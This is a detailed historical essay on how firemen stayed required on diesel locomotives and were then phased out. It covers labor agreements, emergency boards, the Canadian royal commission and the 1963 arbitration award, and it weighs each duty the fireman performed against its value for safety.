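# What required human positions in automated systems have done for safety

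## How a fireman came to be required on diesel locomotives

A required position is a job that a law, a regulation or a collective agreement obliges an operator to fill, whether or not the operator thinks anyone needs to do it. Defenders usually describe such jobs as safeguards, while critics call them featherbedding, meaning that a rule keeps people on the payroll for work that no longer exists. The fireman on American and Canadian diesel locomotives is the best documented case. Firemen had tended the boilers that drove steam locomotives. Diesels have no such boiler, yet for decades after the changeover a fireman kept riding in the cab with the engineer, the person who drives the locomotive. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed to investigate the dispute over firemen, described it as the nation's longest labor dispute still running. Similar arguments have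 since come up over airliner crews and over laws that assign a person to check an AI system.

### The work in the cab, on steam and on diesel

A steam locomotive burns fuel in a firebox to boil water, and the fireman's first duty was to keep that fire going. According to *Beyond the Last Mile*, Time's 1963 profile of the firemen's union president H. E. Gilbert, the young Gilbert sometimes shoveled 20 tons of coal in a 16-hour day. Hand-firing was already declining by then. Many steam locomotives had mechanical stokers or burned oil, so their firemen mostly worked valves. At the end of 1947, the large railroads had nearly 40,000 locomotives of all types, of which 12,575 were hand-fired, according to Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949). When the fire allowed, the fireman also watched the track, called out signals so that he and the engineer could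 check each other, and looked back along the train on curves. The job also trained firemen to become engineers. A book about it published by the firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen (1927), has chapters on learning to be an engineer and on promotion.

A diesel-electric locomotive burns its fuel inside the engine's cylinders, and the engine turns a generator that powers motors on the wheels. Pumps supply the fuel and the engineer's throttle regulates it, so no one has to feed a fire. *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees* (Agnew, 1952), a doctoral thesis that relies heavily on hearing transcripts, concluded that the fireman no longer helped produce power but still watched signals. He now also spent time in the engine room behind the cab.

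A Union Pacific fireman, L. J. Fry, described that engine-room work to an emergency board in 1943. Leaving Omaha, he checked gauges and valves, adjusted the ventilators that cooled the engines, and felt each exhaust stack to tell whether every cylinder was firing. He also blew soot out of the small boiler that heated the passenger cars. The first round took 35 to 40 minutes and later ones about twenty. He testified that he spent no time watching signals because "We are instructed to stay out of the cab." Other railroads ordered their firemen to be in the cab on certain stretches of line, and some let the engineer decide. In 1949, the union's own witnesses estimated that firemen across all road diesels spent about 30 percent of running time in the engine room. The railroads' estimate was well below that.

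Some of this work existed because there was a fireman to do it. The builders had designed the first diesels for a single operator and made most of the apparatus automatic. According to Agnew, after the union won a second person in the cab, the carriers asked the builders to make a few of the automatic controls manual again. The fireman ended up with four manual controls: the radiator shutter, a fuel strainer that he reversed about once an hour, and two foot pedals that cleaned the train-heating boiler and its stack. Freight trains need no heating, so a freight fireman had only the first two. Agnew's account relies on testimony from the chief engineer of General Motors' locomotive division, who had reason to support his customers, the carriers, and it may make the tasks sound more contrived than they were. But Emergency Board No. 70 observed in 1949 that builders had recently been replacing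 hand controls with automatic ones, which suggests that the manual versions had not been technically necessary.

In the 1950s a freight train's crew of five included a fireman. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* (Horowitz, 1960) describes the usual crew on the Canadian Pacific Railway: the engineer, the fireman and a head-end trainman rode in the locomotive cab, and the conductor and a rear-end trainman rode in the caboose at the back. American railroads also put three people in the cab but called the head-end trainman the head brakeman. In freight yards, the engineer and fireman stayed on the locomotive while a foreman and two yardmen directed its movements. The dispute over the fireman was therefore about a third person in the cab on freight trains and a second person on passenger trains.

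### One person in the cab

The railroads did not expect to need a fireman on diesels. Since 1905 they had run rail motorcars, which were passenger cars with their own engines, with one operator and no fireman, and they saw the first diesels as similar. Diesels began switching cars in yards in 1925. The first diesel streamliner, the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad's Zephyr, went into regular service on November 11, 1934, according to *Way of the Zephyrs*, a history of the line's fast trains. The Burlington's 1927 contract required two men in the cab of every ordinary locomotive, but no contract covered streamliners, *Time* reported during the dispute that followed. The company put only an engineer in each streamliner's cab.

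A dead-man control replaced the second man. It is a pedal, or part of the brake handle, that the engineer has to hold in position while the train moves. If he lets go, the engines drop to idling speed and the brakes come on. The device responds if the engineer collapses and releases the control, but it cannot detect a missed signal. The unions also warned that a dying engineer might slump on the pedal, which the carriers thought very unlikely. Emergency Board No. 70, which generally sided with the carriers, still had "reasonable doubts" about how far anyone could rely on the device.

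The Zephyrs ran this way for slightly over a year. Emergency Board No. 70 later judged the safety and punctuality of the early one-engineer diesels quite satisfactory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only a handful of trains, a rare accident might not happen within a year, and on some roads a mechanic called a maintainer rode in the engine room while the engineer was alone in the cab.

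After the firemen's union threatened to strike, the Burlington agreed on 9 December 1935 to carry a fireman on its diesel trains. The Union Pacific had made a similar agreement for its streamliners in November 1933, at the engineers' request, and three New England railroads followed in June 1936. The Burlington agreement defined the job as inspecting and attending to the motor, generator, heating, lighting and air conditioning during the trip. These were a mechanic's duties, and nearly all of them took the fireman out of the cab, whereas the union later argued most strongly that an engineer should never be alone at the front. Safety was already part of the union's case, since it was urging the need for two men at the head of the train, but it had not yet asked that both stay there.

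### The National Diesel Agreement and the 90,000-pound line

In October 1936 the union asked every railroad for a fireman on all types of power in all classes of service. The National Diesel Agreement, signed on 28 February 1937 and effective from 15 March, met this demand only in part. It required railroads to employ a "fireman (helper)", a title borrowed from electric locomotives, on any streamlined or main-line through passenger train, whatever its locomotive weighed. It also required one on any diesel or other non-steam locomotive, on the road or in the yard, with more than 90,000 pounds resting on its powered wheels (its "weight on drivers"). The helper had to come from the ranks of the firemen. Most existing rail motorcars stayed exempt.

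Weight on drivers affects how hard a locomotive can pull, but it has no obvious bearing on how many people should be watching the track. The two sides had accepted that small engines could do without a fireman, disagreed about what counted as small, and compromised on 90,000 pounds. Emergency Board No. 70 thought they had set the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", probably because neither expected many locomotives to fall near it. Horowitz notes that most diesels then in use were already heavier. A Canadian royal commission, which investigated firemen on the Canadian Pacific in 1957, found no evidence that safety depended on which side of 90,000 pounds a locomotive fell.

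The line changed what railroads bought. They began buying small yard engines of 44 tons, or 88,000 pounds, which one engineer could run alone. Counsel for the firemen complained in 1943 of a "rather petty method of avoiding putting a fireman on". The carriers replied that they had bargained for a line and meant to use it. They also presented figures from seven Western railroads for 1939 to 1941, when yard diesels with two men had 24.57 accidents per million locomotive miles and those with one man had 18.23. These figures show little about the effect of crew size, because the one-man engines were lighter, and engines of that kind typically moved a few cars at a time, slowly, in small yards. They would probably have had fewer accidents with any crew.

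Estimates of what the 1937 agreement cost are not quite consistent. Horowitz reports an extra $445,000 a year in payroll and, from the union's own magazine, some 700 additional jobs. Agnew ties the $445,000 to about 230 helpers on the diesels then in service, and the union's president, D. B. Robertson, also put the number of immediate hirings at 230. The $445,000 works out to about $1,900 each for 230 people, a believable year's pay at the time, but only about $640 each for 700, which is too low to be believable. The higher count may include jobs on the electric and gasoline-powered locomotives that the agreement also covered.

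Either way the sum was small, and Robertson told his local officers that the jobs on locomotives not yet built mattered more. He was right. Fewer than 1 percent of American locomotives were diesels in 1937, but by 1958, Horowitz reports, about 32,000 firemen were working on diesels in freight and yard service, at a cost of just over $200 million a year.

### Contract, state law and federal rule

Diesels carried firemen mainly because of this contract. Time's *Tug of War* (1961) reported that "by contract, diesel engines must still carry firemen". A contract binds only the railroads and unions that sign it, and they can trade its terms for something else. In 1956 the American carriers proposed letting management decide on the use of firemen, then withdrew the proposal as part of a three-year wage settlement.

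Some states, including Arkansas, also had full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew for trains. A railroad and a union cannot bargain such a law away; a legislature has to repeal it or a court has to strike it down. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook Railroad* (1969), the D.C. Circuit described an earlier ruling about firemen whose jobs a railroad could have abolished under a binding arbitration award. Only a state full-crew law had prevented it from doing so. The award had expired by the time the state repealed the law, and the court held that the railroad had missed its chance to remove the men.

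The remaining form is a federal regulation, which an agency writes under powers from Congress and which applies nationwide regardless of labor contracts. The current American rule on train crew size is one, but no agency wrote one for the diesel fireman. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw railroad safety at the time, investigated the accidents that the unions cited in 1943. As the carriers' lawyers pointed out, it did not recommend keeping a fireman in the cab at all times.

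### How the Railway Labor Act handled the dispute

Because the fireman's job was contractual, the Railway Labor Act governed how it could be changed. The National Mediation Board's *1960 Annual Report* (1960) describes the Act as the law on labor-management relations for railroads and airlines. The terms of an agreement under the Act stay in force until the parties change them, and a side that wants a change has to go through a fixed series of steps.

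On 30 June 1947 the firemen's union served formal notices on 160 railroads, seeking a second fireman on road diesels. The parties met, and in January 1949 the railroads refused any change. Both sides then called in the National Mediation Board, a federal agency whose mediators can propose terms but cannot impose them. When mediation failed, the board offered voluntary arbitration, in which an outside panel would make a decision binding on both sides. The union accepted and the railroads declined.

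At that point the President can appoint an emergency board if the Mediation Board believes that a stoppage would deprive the country of essential transportation. President Truman did so on 15 February 1949, naming three members with no financial stake in either side. An emergency board holds hearings and recommends terms, normally within 30 days, though this one got two extensions and took nearly 6,000 pages of testimony and argument. Neither side has to accept the recommendations, but neither may change conditions while the board works or for 30 days after it reports. After that, the law allows "self-help", meaning the carriers may put their own terms into effect and the union may strike.

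No president wanted self-help on a national scale. In 1963, Emergency Board No. 154 estimated that a general railroad strike would halt traffic on 92 percent of the country's track mileage. By that summer the parties had exhausted every step of the dispute process over the carriers' plan to remove firemen, and the unions had turned down arbitration, as the carriers had in 1949. Congress then ordered arbitration by statute for the first time. Arbitration Board 282, the panel it created, had three public members, two from the unions and two from the carriers, so the public members held the deciding votes. Its award could bind the parties for no more than two years, after which they would return to bargaining.

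### The dispute in outline, 1937 to 1985

- **1937.** The National Diesel Agreement puts a fireman on most diesels.
- **1943 and 1949.** Emergency boards reject, with a limited exception for fast passenger trains in 1943, the unions' requests for another person on the locomotive.
- **1950.** The firemen strike four large railroads on 10 May, demanding a second fireman on diesels of several units, as Haskell (1950), in *R.R. Firemen on Strike for Jobs and Safety*, reported for a socialist newspaper. Time counted 18,000 strikers. An agreement on 17 May leaves the 1937 terms almost unchanged.
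- **1957 to 1959.** The Canadian royal commission finds no need for firemen on freight and yard diesels. The union strikes the Canadian Pacific in May 1958, gets little support from other unions and gives in after three days. It accepts the same principle on the Canadian National in 1959.
- **1959.** On 2 November the American carriers propose to decide for themselves when to use firemen in freight and yard service.
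- **1962 and 1963.** A presidential commission and then Arbitration Board 282 find that most of these jobs are not essential, and the award lets the carriers begin to eliminate them.
- **1966.** The union strikes eight railroads, ostensibly, as Time's *Walking the Rails* has it, for an apprenticeship program that would train firemen as engineers.
- **1970.** With some 18,000 jobs gone, Emergency Board No. 177 declines to restore them. It proposes to merge the fireman's work with the brakeman's and to let the old job die out as its holders leave.
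- **1972 and 1985.** The parties settle on attrition in 1972, and a national agreement in 1985 provides for the end of the craft itself.

Each panel had to work out what the fireman did on an ordinary run and whether the engineer, the head brakeman or a device like the dead-man control could do it instead. After 1964, panels could also examine the record of what changed on the railroads once he was gone. The same questions apply to any required position, and answering them depends on distinguishing useful duties from essential ones, which the parties often confused. A useful duty helps when somebody does it, while an essential duty is one that an operator cannot drop, or pass to another worker or a machine, without losing safety.

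## Testing the fireman's duties one by one

Three panels examined the fireman's duties between 1943 and 1957. Two American emergency boards, in 1943 and 1949, had to decide whether diesels needed a second fireman. Canada's Kellock Commission (1957), a royal commission chaired by the judge R. L. Kellock, had to decide whether the Canadian Pacific's freight and yard diesels needed any fireman at all. Each panel went through the duties the union said the fireman performed, looking at how often each was needed and whether another crew member or a device could do it.

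### The American boards and the second fireman

By 1943 railroads were coupling up to four diesel units together and driving them from one cab. The fireman had more machinery to patrol, which took him away from the engineer. The engineers' union asked for an assistant engineer, and the firemen's union asked for another fireman. The 1943 board generally refused both requests, according to Emergency Board No. 70, which reviewed the same issue in 1949. But the 1943 board found that on fast main-line passenger trains with several units, safety required the fireman to stay in the cab whenever the train was moving. A railroad would have to add a man only if this rule left engine-room work that required another man. Freight trains did not need the rule because the head brakeman watched signals while the fireman was away.

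The firemen came back in 1947 with a larger demand. Their union wanted a fireman in the cab of every road diesel at all times, even when the train stood in a siding, and an additional fireman for the engine rooms. The carriers estimated that this would cost more than $40 million a year. Horowitz calls this the 1948 case, but the board's report is dated 19 September 1949. The union assured the board that it was not asking for featherbedding and that a fireman should ride only if the train needed his services. The board could therefore treat the case as a factual question of whether a diesel had two jobs that somebody must do.

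The union's first argument was about speed, and it produced a table of the speed limits on different stretches of track. The board replied that a limit does not show how fast trains actually run. Freight trains averaged 16.1 miles per hour in 1948, slower than before the war, and most of the fastest scheduled freights averaged about 30. But averages hide the fast stretches, where a missed signal does the most harm. The board's better argument was that steam trains ran under the same limits, and the union wanted no extra man on those.

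The union also submitted 196 federal accident reports covering about 14 years. Of these, 96 dealt with collisions, derailments and crossing accidents, where a lookout might have mattered, and the fireman had been in the cab in 77 (80 percent). This is weak evidence for the board's view that existing rules already put a second lookout there when danger arose, because firemen were in the cab most of the time anyway. The carriers had timed 311 freight runs and found the fireman out of the cab for about 14 percent of the running time; the union's figure was 30 percent. At those rates, he would have been present at roughly 70 to 86 percent of freight accidents even if his presence made no difference. The reports are too few, and mix too many kinds of train, to rule out a modest benefit. The board also acknowledged that accidents a fireman had prevented left no record.

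The case for a man in the engine room rested largely on fires and on explosions in the crankcase, the housing around a diesel engine's crankshaft, where oil vapor can ignite. The reports described 28 such explosions and three fires, or slightly more than two events a year. The union said many more explosions had gone uninvestigated because they did little harm. The carriers answered that almost none of the explosions gave a warning that a patrolling fireman could notice, and that anyone standing next to the engine was most at risk. The board agreed that a second fireman could do little about a significant share of the explosions, and it preferred changes to the engines. The ordinary work did not fill a job either. In the union's own survey of 802 trips, about 70 percent of the time firemen spent out of the cab went to routine patrols and about 6 percent to answering alarms.

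These findings reflected the board's concern that there would be "virtually no limit to the manpower demands" if any remote gain in safety justified another man. The board estimated that the proposal would raise safety very slightly while nearly doubling the number of firemen's jobs on diesels.

### The brakeman's lookout and the five coincidences

On freight trains, the deciding question was whether the head brakeman was a good enough lookout. The union said he was not, because he had to keep looking back at his train and could not take over the locomotive. Emergency Board No. 70 replied that the engineer and the fireman had to look back too. The brakeman took the same examinations as a fireman and had done most of the watching on hand-fired engines. If the engineer collapsed, the brakeman needed only to stop the train.

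The union's best precedent was a 1937 decision in which the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered railroads to fit mechanical stokers to large steam locomotives, partly so that the fireman could watch the track. The board found that the reasoning behind the order worked against the union. The boiler of a large steam locomotive left the engineer only narrow slits for front windows, and on straight track he could not see the left rail for some distance ahead, so the fireman watched what the engineer could not see. From a diesel cab, the engineer could see the whole track himself.

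That left the moments when the fireman was in the engine room and the brakeman was away as well. The board reasoned that an accident would then require five things to happen together:

- Both men were out of the cab.
- The engineer died or collapsed.
- He slumped so that the dead-man pedal stayed down, or the device failed.
- The line had no automatic train control, which stops a train when the engineer fails to respond to a warning.
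- A hazard lay ahead before either man returned.

The board thought this too remote to justify a rule. Its reasoning depends on each safeguard working, yet the board noted elsewhere that at least one railroad had apparently disconnected the pedal because the engineers' union demanded it. On that railroad the third condition was already half met. On two others the brakeman regularly rode elsewhere and the engineer had no arrangement for calling him forward. The board conceded that the odds were considerably worse in such cases but still found the danger too slight.

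The union also wanted firemen on the small yard engines that the 1937 agreement exempted. The Pennsylvania Railroad already had firemen on such engines, and its records show that they called about ten signals in an average shift of 7 hours and 19 minutes. Most of those calls repeated what the engineer could see for himself. If he lost sight of the men on the ground, he had to stop, which gave them time to move to where he could see them. The board, whose members had ridden one of these engines in Norwich, Connecticut, kept the exemption.

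### Canada asks whether freight diesels need a fireman at all

The American boards had assumed the first fireman was needed, but the Canadian dispute was about whether to keep him. In 1956 the Canadian Pacific proposed to stop using firemen on freight and yard diesels. A work stoppage followed in January 1957 and ended when both sides agreed to an inquiry. The commissioners heard 119 witnesses, rode in the cabs, and watched operations at every place the union asked them to visit.

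These visits settled the argument about passing signals. In switching, men on the ground direct the engineer by hand or lantern. He sits on the right side of the cab, and the union said the fireman, on the left, had to relay signals given on his side. Both parties agreed that it was better for the engineer to see the signals himself, but the union maintained that the track layout made this impossible at some places. After touring them, its counsel conceded that the ground crew could always place themselves where the engineer would see them, except at a few spots in the Toronto terminals. For Toronto, the company was providing dual-control engines, which an engineer can drive from either side. It also offered radio between the locomotive and the rear of its freight trains on the main lines west of Calgary and Fort MacLeod. The commission found that passing signals did not require a fireman.

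The union argued that without the fireman nobody would be watching the left side. Firemen described accidents they had averted by warning the engineer about people or vehicles on the track. The Kellock Commission answered that most of these accounts depended on both the engineer and the head-end trainman failing to notice the danger, which the evidence did not support. The trainman also sat on the left and had the same duty to keep watch. Passenger trains managed with two people in the cab. When the union said that only a dedicated lookout would make operations foolproof, the commission replied that the same logic would justify a fourth or fifth man. In yards, a man riding on the front step of the locomotive could see better than anyone in the cab. The commission accepted that a few yards might need a larger ground crew, which would cost much less than keeping some 2,400 firemen.

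The union could cite the company's own instructions as evidence that firemen were needed for mechanical help, since the Canadian Pacific had required them to inspect the engines and pass examinations on them. Early diesels had unreliable manual controls, but by 1957 most of these controls were automatic. Shop staff inspected each locomotive every 6,000 miles, and the crews did not even carry tools for repairs. If an alarm sounded, the engineer could stop and reset the device himself. The commissioners encountered only one alarm in all their travels on the railway, and its cause was minor. They found no need for a fireman here either. The evidence was not quite neutral, though, because the company assigned the duties and could remove them shortly before an inquiry assessed them. It issued its system-wide bulletin relieving firemen of mechanical checks in October 1956, while the dispute was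 before a conciliation board, and it later withdrew the examination rule for revision. The union had also influenced the duties, by securing engine-room tasks for firemen in the 1930s.

The last claim was that the fireman could relieve an engineer who fell ill or had to leave the controls. The commission found sudden collapse very rare, and a fireman was not necessarily a qualified engineer. The train only had to be stopped, which a dead-man control could do, as could the head-end trainman by opening an emergency valve. The company was fitting dead-man controls to all its road freight engines but did not plan to fit them to yard engines, which moved at six miles per hour or less. Of its operating officers who testified, only the superintendent in Toronto wanted them on yard engines. The commission agreed with him, because a yard engine with an unconscious engineer might run onto a main line.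 It treated the ability to stop the engine as essential and said any locomotive without the device should carry an employee who could reach the controls and stop it.

European railways had written some of their requirements this way. In France a second man had to ride in the cab of a road locomotive only if it had no dead-man control, and his sole responsibility was to stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The Dutch carried an unskilled laborer in the engine room of some older passenger cars, where there had been fires the driver did not notice. His only duty was to stop the train by pulling a plug if he saw smoke. The union's counsel admitted that European practice was a "serious obstacle" to his case, though he pointed out that trains there were generally lighter and stations closer together.

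In Canada, too, the Quebec, North Shore and Labrador Railway ran ore trains of up to 16,000 tons without firemen, although its 357-mile line had only one public crossing. The Canadian Pacific's self-propelled passenger cars, with one person in the control cab, had 0.47 accidents per million train-miles between 1949 and early 1956. The commission called this as good as the record of other trains. The cars had two accidents in 4.2 million miles, so one more would have raised the rate by half.

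### When a duplicate is a second check

The Kellock Commission concluded that the fireman's functions had either disappeared or become "a mere duplication" of what others did. This is a good reason to drop him when the duty is producing power or repairing engines, but a weaker one when the duty is keeping watch, because a second watcher may notice what the first one missed.

Suppose an engineer and a trainman each miss one warning in 100, independently of each other. Together they would miss one in 10,000, and a third independent watcher with the same record would reduce that to one in a million. The gain in a real cab is smaller because the watchers are not independent. Fog hides a signal from all of them, and each may pay less attention because the others are there. Only evidence can show how much smaller the gain is. It can't be determined by asking whether somebody else could do the watching,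 since the answer is yes for every lookout after the first.

The commission was right that the union's argument had no obvious stopping point, but each added lookout is worth less than the one before, so it is consistent to want two or three and refuse a fifth. The choice depends on how many accidents another lookout would prevent and what else the same money could buy. Emergency Board No. 70 thought that other precautions might work better than another fireman, but said it lacked the information and the authority to compare them. Neither panel had an estimate of how many accidents another lookout would prevent.

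Examining the duties one at a time can also leave the same person covering all of them. In the Canadian findings, the head-end trainman watches the left side, checks the engineer's reading of signals and stops the train if the engineer collapses, on top of his own work on the ground. These jobs can conflict. If a drawbar, the bar that couples two cars, breaks on the road, one trainman has to walk back to protect the rear of the train and another may have to protect the front, just when the repair needs more people. The commission replied that such cases were rare and would cause delay, which is probably fair, since the train is standing still. It said it had considered the duties both singly and as a whole, but its reasoning about them as a whole takes up one sentence. For road freight, its conclusion also depends on the trainman remaining in the cab, because its argument about lookout would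 no longer apply if a railway later removed him too.

### Why passenger trains kept the fireman

The company had proposed to remove firemen only from freight and yard service, and the government asked the commission only about those services. Passenger trains were left out because the fireman was the second person in the cab, whereas on a freight train he was the third. The commission's standard for a train on the road was two people, one on each side of the cab, and passenger trains already met it. The company also intended to draw its future engineers from the passenger firemen.

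So the commission accepted the passenger fireman without testing his duties. It used passenger trains to show that two people were enough, but its evidence also raised the question of whether one might be. The Canadian Pacific's self-propelled cars ran at up to 100 miles per hour with one person in the control cab, and engineers in the Netherlands worked alone on every locomotive.

By 1949, the American rule that kept firemen in the cab of fast passenger trains had been partly tested, because firemen sometimes broke it to attend to the engines. The union argued that only an extra man would make the rule workable. The alternative was to stop the train, which happened on one railroad 11 times in about 6,000 trips, for a total delay of 85 minutes. Among the accidents the union submitted, Emergency Board No. 70 found only one to a multi-unit streamliner while the fireman was out of the cab, and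 a damaged wheel had caused it. The board left the fireman on the train but doubted that he had to be in his seat every minute, and it suggested that the two sides might negotiate a looser rule.

### The jobs, the protection plan and the 1958 strike

Horowitz puts the number of Canadian Pacific firemen in freight and yard service at about 2,475, and the commission's average for the year to November 1956 was 2,478. The company expected to save $5.7 million a year at first and $11.6 million a year once it had replaced all its steam locomotives. The larger figure equaled 28 percent of its net railway operating income in 1956.

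The company's plan for the existing firemen depended on when they had been hired. About 1,900 who had started before April 1953 would keep their right to work as firemen and to become engineers, and the company would not replace them when they left. Some 477 hired over the next three years would move to jobs as trainmen or yardmen with guaranteed minimum pay. The 100 or so who joined after March 1956, when the company had already announced its intentions, would get only preference over new applicants. The company estimated the cost at more than $38 million, because it would take ten years to absorb everyone. The commission adopted the plan and justified the expense as compensation for men who had spent years learning a skill that the railway no longer needed. Roughly three-quarters of the firemen could therefore stay on for a time, as an openly protected group, in a job that the commission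 had found unnecessary.

The union rejected the recommendations, and during its strike in May 1958 trains ran for three days with no fireman in the diesel cab. Three days is too short to tell us much about safety, but the strike showed that the union could no longer halt the trains. The union signed an agreement that included the commission's terms. When the Canadian National made the same demand, the firemen called a strike for 1 May 1959, cancelled it a few days before, and settled on similar terms with later effective dates. Horowitz thought in 1960 that after losing in Canada the union had little chance of defeating the American railroads on the same issue.

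## What the presidential commission and the arbitration board decided

In notices of November 1959, the American railroads had already asked for what their Canadian counterparts got and proposed changes to pay and crew size. The unions replied with their own notices in September 1960, in which the firemen asked for helpers on some locomotives that the national agreement exempted. Both sides doubted that ordinary bargaining could settle so much at once, and in October 1960 they agreed to send the whole dispute to a presidential commission.

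### The Rifkind commission

President Eisenhower named fifteen members that December, five each from the railroads, the unions and the public. Simon Rifkind, a New York lawyer and former judge, became chairman in March 1961. According to Emergency Board No. 154, the commission held 96 days of public hearings over 13 months, producing 15,306 pages of transcript, and its public members rode trains to watch the work. The commission's conclusions were not binding. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President Upon Receiving Report of the Presidential Railroad Commission*, reminded both sides that they had asked for a study, not an arbitration award, and had promised to bargain over whatever remained in dispute.

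The five public members had to write almost the entire report because the railroad and union members spent so much time attacking each other, according to *Railroads*, Time's article on its release. The public members concluded that the railroads were being required to employ thousands of firemen who were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations". Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985) quoted this passage when it reviewed the dispute 23 years later. The public members gave particular weight to the Canadian findings. They recommended that the railroads hire no more firemen for freight and yard work, but said a few unusual runs might still need one.

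The public members made an exception for passenger trains, where they thought the fireman provided a necessary margin of safety at high speed. As in Canada, he was the second person in the cab of a passenger train but only the third on a freight train. The public members wanted two people in the cab on the road. In yards, where engines moved slowly, they accepted that the engineer would often be alone on the locomotive without a fireman, but only if it had a working dead-man control that could stop it.

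Most of the money in their proposal would go to men with less than ten years' seniority. Men with more seniority would keep their jobs and full rights. The less senior men would get three months' to a year's notice, then dismissal pay that rose with length of service. A man with five years would receive 60 percent of his old pay for 36 months and could keep anything he earned elsewhere. The railroads would give dismissed men preference when hiring and pay for up to two years of retraining, although Time put the railroads' share of that cost at 75 percent.

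The railroads accepted the report but grumbled that these provisions were extreme. All five union members dissented, complaining that the report treated "living men as pieces of rolling stock". More generous terms could have met that complaint, but not the union's other claim, that trains would be less safe. Over the next decade, negotiators made much more progress on the treatment of the men than on the safety question.

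Bargaining on the report failed because the unions would discuss only the original notices. In July 1962 the railroads announced that they would change the rules without the unions' agreement. They later said they would impose their 1959 demands instead of the commission's milder terms, and the unions sued. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that both sides were free to resort to self-help, meaning strikes or imposed rule changes, unless the President appointed an emergency board, which he did on 3 April.

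### Work that somebody else could do

The three members of Emergency Board No. 154 had no time to repeat the commission's inquiry and spent most of their effort on mediation. Their report of 13 May 1963 is only twelve pages, but it describes the disagreement more accurately than either side did in public. They wrote that the railroads did not dispute the need for most of the freight fireman's work, from keeping a lookout to dealing with locomotive faults. The railroads claimed that two people could do all of it instead of three, except in very unusual circumstances, without loss of safety or an undue burden on those who remained.

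The unions had moved as well. They implied that the railroads could do without firemen on a significant number of daylight jobs in yards and on branch lines. If both sides conceded that some jobs needed a fireman and some did not, what they lacked was a way of telling which was which. The board suggested this procedure:

1. When a fireman's job falls vacant and the railroad would have to hire someone new to fill it, the railroad may leave it empty after notifying the unions.
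2. If no union protests in writing within five days, the job stays empty.
3. A union that protests must be ready to show that losing the job would unduly endanger safety or unduly burden the other workers.
4. The two sides try to settle the matter by negotiation.
5. If they have not settled it within 15 days, it goes to a neutral referee, who has another 15 days to decide.
6. The job remains empty in the meantime.

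To avoid thousands of separate protests, the referee would help the two sides choose "key jobs", each representing a category of similar jobs, so that one decision settled the whole category. The board went job by job because it held that words like safety and hardship have little meaning apart from a particular time and place. A fireman might matter on a winding line with unguarded crossings but be of little use on a straight one.

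This was a sensible design, but it depended heavily on who had to prove what. Accidents on any one run are rare, so a union could seldom have shown from the record that a run was dangerous without a fireman, and a trial of a few weeks would not have shown much either. In practice the referee would have had to judge from the features of the run. The firemen's union's notice of November 1965, which Emergency Board No. 177 reprinted, shows what such a test might look like. It listed daylight jobs that could do without a fireman, using conditions a referee could check. A branch-line train qualified only if it had a single locomotive unit and no more than 35 cars, never exceeded 30 miles per hour, covered no more than 100 miles in a shift of up to eight hours, and never ran for more than two hours without a break. In yards, the union excluded jobs where curves, obstructions or unprotected crossings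 called for an extra lookout. The conditions were narrow, though, and even on the jobs that qualified a railroad could leave out the fireman only to avoid hiring a new one.

The railroads accepted the board's report, and the unions said they would consider it a basis for negotiation. By July the talks had failed. The Secretary of Labor proposed to settle any remaining differences himself in a ruling that would last two years, and President Kennedy then proposed Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg as arbitrator. The railroads accepted both proposals, but the unions refused them. In mid-August the unions agreed to arbitration in principle, but the two sides could not agree on how to conduct it, and Congress stepped in on 28 August.

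### The act and the award

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-108* (1963) prohibited strikes, lockouts and unilateral rule changes over the 1959 and 1960 notices, and canceled any such changes already in effect. It sent only two issues, the use of firemen and the size of the rest of the crew, to the new Arbitration Board 282 and returned everything else to bargaining. The board had 90 days to make its award, which would take effect 60 days after filing. Congress told the arbitrators to consider the award's effect on "adequate and safe transportation service to the public" and on the interests of the railroads and the workers, along with anything the two sides had tentatively agreed. The board therefore had to weigh safety against cost and jobs rather than find the safest possible crew.

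The board filed its award on 26 November 1963. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that both union members dissented, so the decision depended on the votes of the railroads' members and the three neutral members. The neutral members rejected the charge, which they called "frequently and irresponsibly made", that firemen were paid to do nothing. They found that firemen did useful work, but agreed with the commission that this work was not essential enough to justify a rule putting a fireman on every freight and yard diesel. They reasoned that on road freight trains the head brakeman was usually in the cab already.

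To apply the general finding to particular trains, the award let each railroad list the crews it thought could work without a fireman. The firemen's union could veto 10 percent of the listed crews in each seniority district (the area within which workers competed for jobs by length of service), and no one could overrule its choice. The arbitrators told both sides to base their choices on safety, excessive workload and adequate service to the public.

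This was quicker than the emergency board's procedure and needed no referee, but the union's share did not depend on how many runs were risky. The union would have to give up some difficult runs in a district that had many of them, and it could keep firemen on jobs with no particular hazard in an easy district. According to Emergency Board No. 208, the arbitrators thought that safety might require a fireman on only a few jobs and possibly none, so they probably saw the 10 percent as a generous allowance for error. It also spared the union from having to prove job by job that a fireman was needed for safety, which was very hard to do.

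The award's one firm safety condition was that no yard engine could run without a fireman until it had a dead-man control in good working order. The neutral members considered only one of the fireman's duties essential in a yard, stopping the engine if the engineer collapsed, and in effect they required the railroad to provide for it in some other way before removing him.

The terms for the men depended on how long and how regularly they had worked:

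| Fireman's record | Treatment under the award |
|---|---|
| Two years' service or less | Immediate dismissal with severance pay |
| More than two years, but no work in the past two | Dismissal without severance pay |
| More than two years, but earnings that showed only part-time work | Severance pay, or the right to work only those jobs that railroads still had to fill |
| Two to ten years, regular work | Right to continue as a fireman, subject to transfer to a comparable job with five years of guaranteed earnings and help with moving costs |
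| More than ten years, regular work | Right to continue as a fireman, with a duty to take required posts first |

Regular firemen in the middle of their careers did better under the arbitration board's terms than under the commission's plan, which would have dismissed everyone with less than ten years of service. The board's terms came partly from understandings the two sides had reached during the summer's negotiations.

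The unions went to court to have the award set aside. Holtzoff (1964), a federal district judge in Washington, upheld it in January, and the appeals court did the same. In March the railroads and the firemen's union agreed to delay implementing the award until the Supreme Court decided whether to hear the case. The Court declined on 27 April 1964, and in May a judge barred the firemen from striking over the award. The railroads could then start to abolish jobs.

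### How many jobs were at stake

Reports of the number of firemen differ. Time wrote in 1962 that the commission wanted to phase out over 40,000 freight and yard firemen. Its 1963 report on the award put the number at 33,000, and Emergency Board No. 208 gave a figure of 30,000. Emergency Board No. 177 reported that the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 jobs under the award, roughly 60 percent of those it covered.

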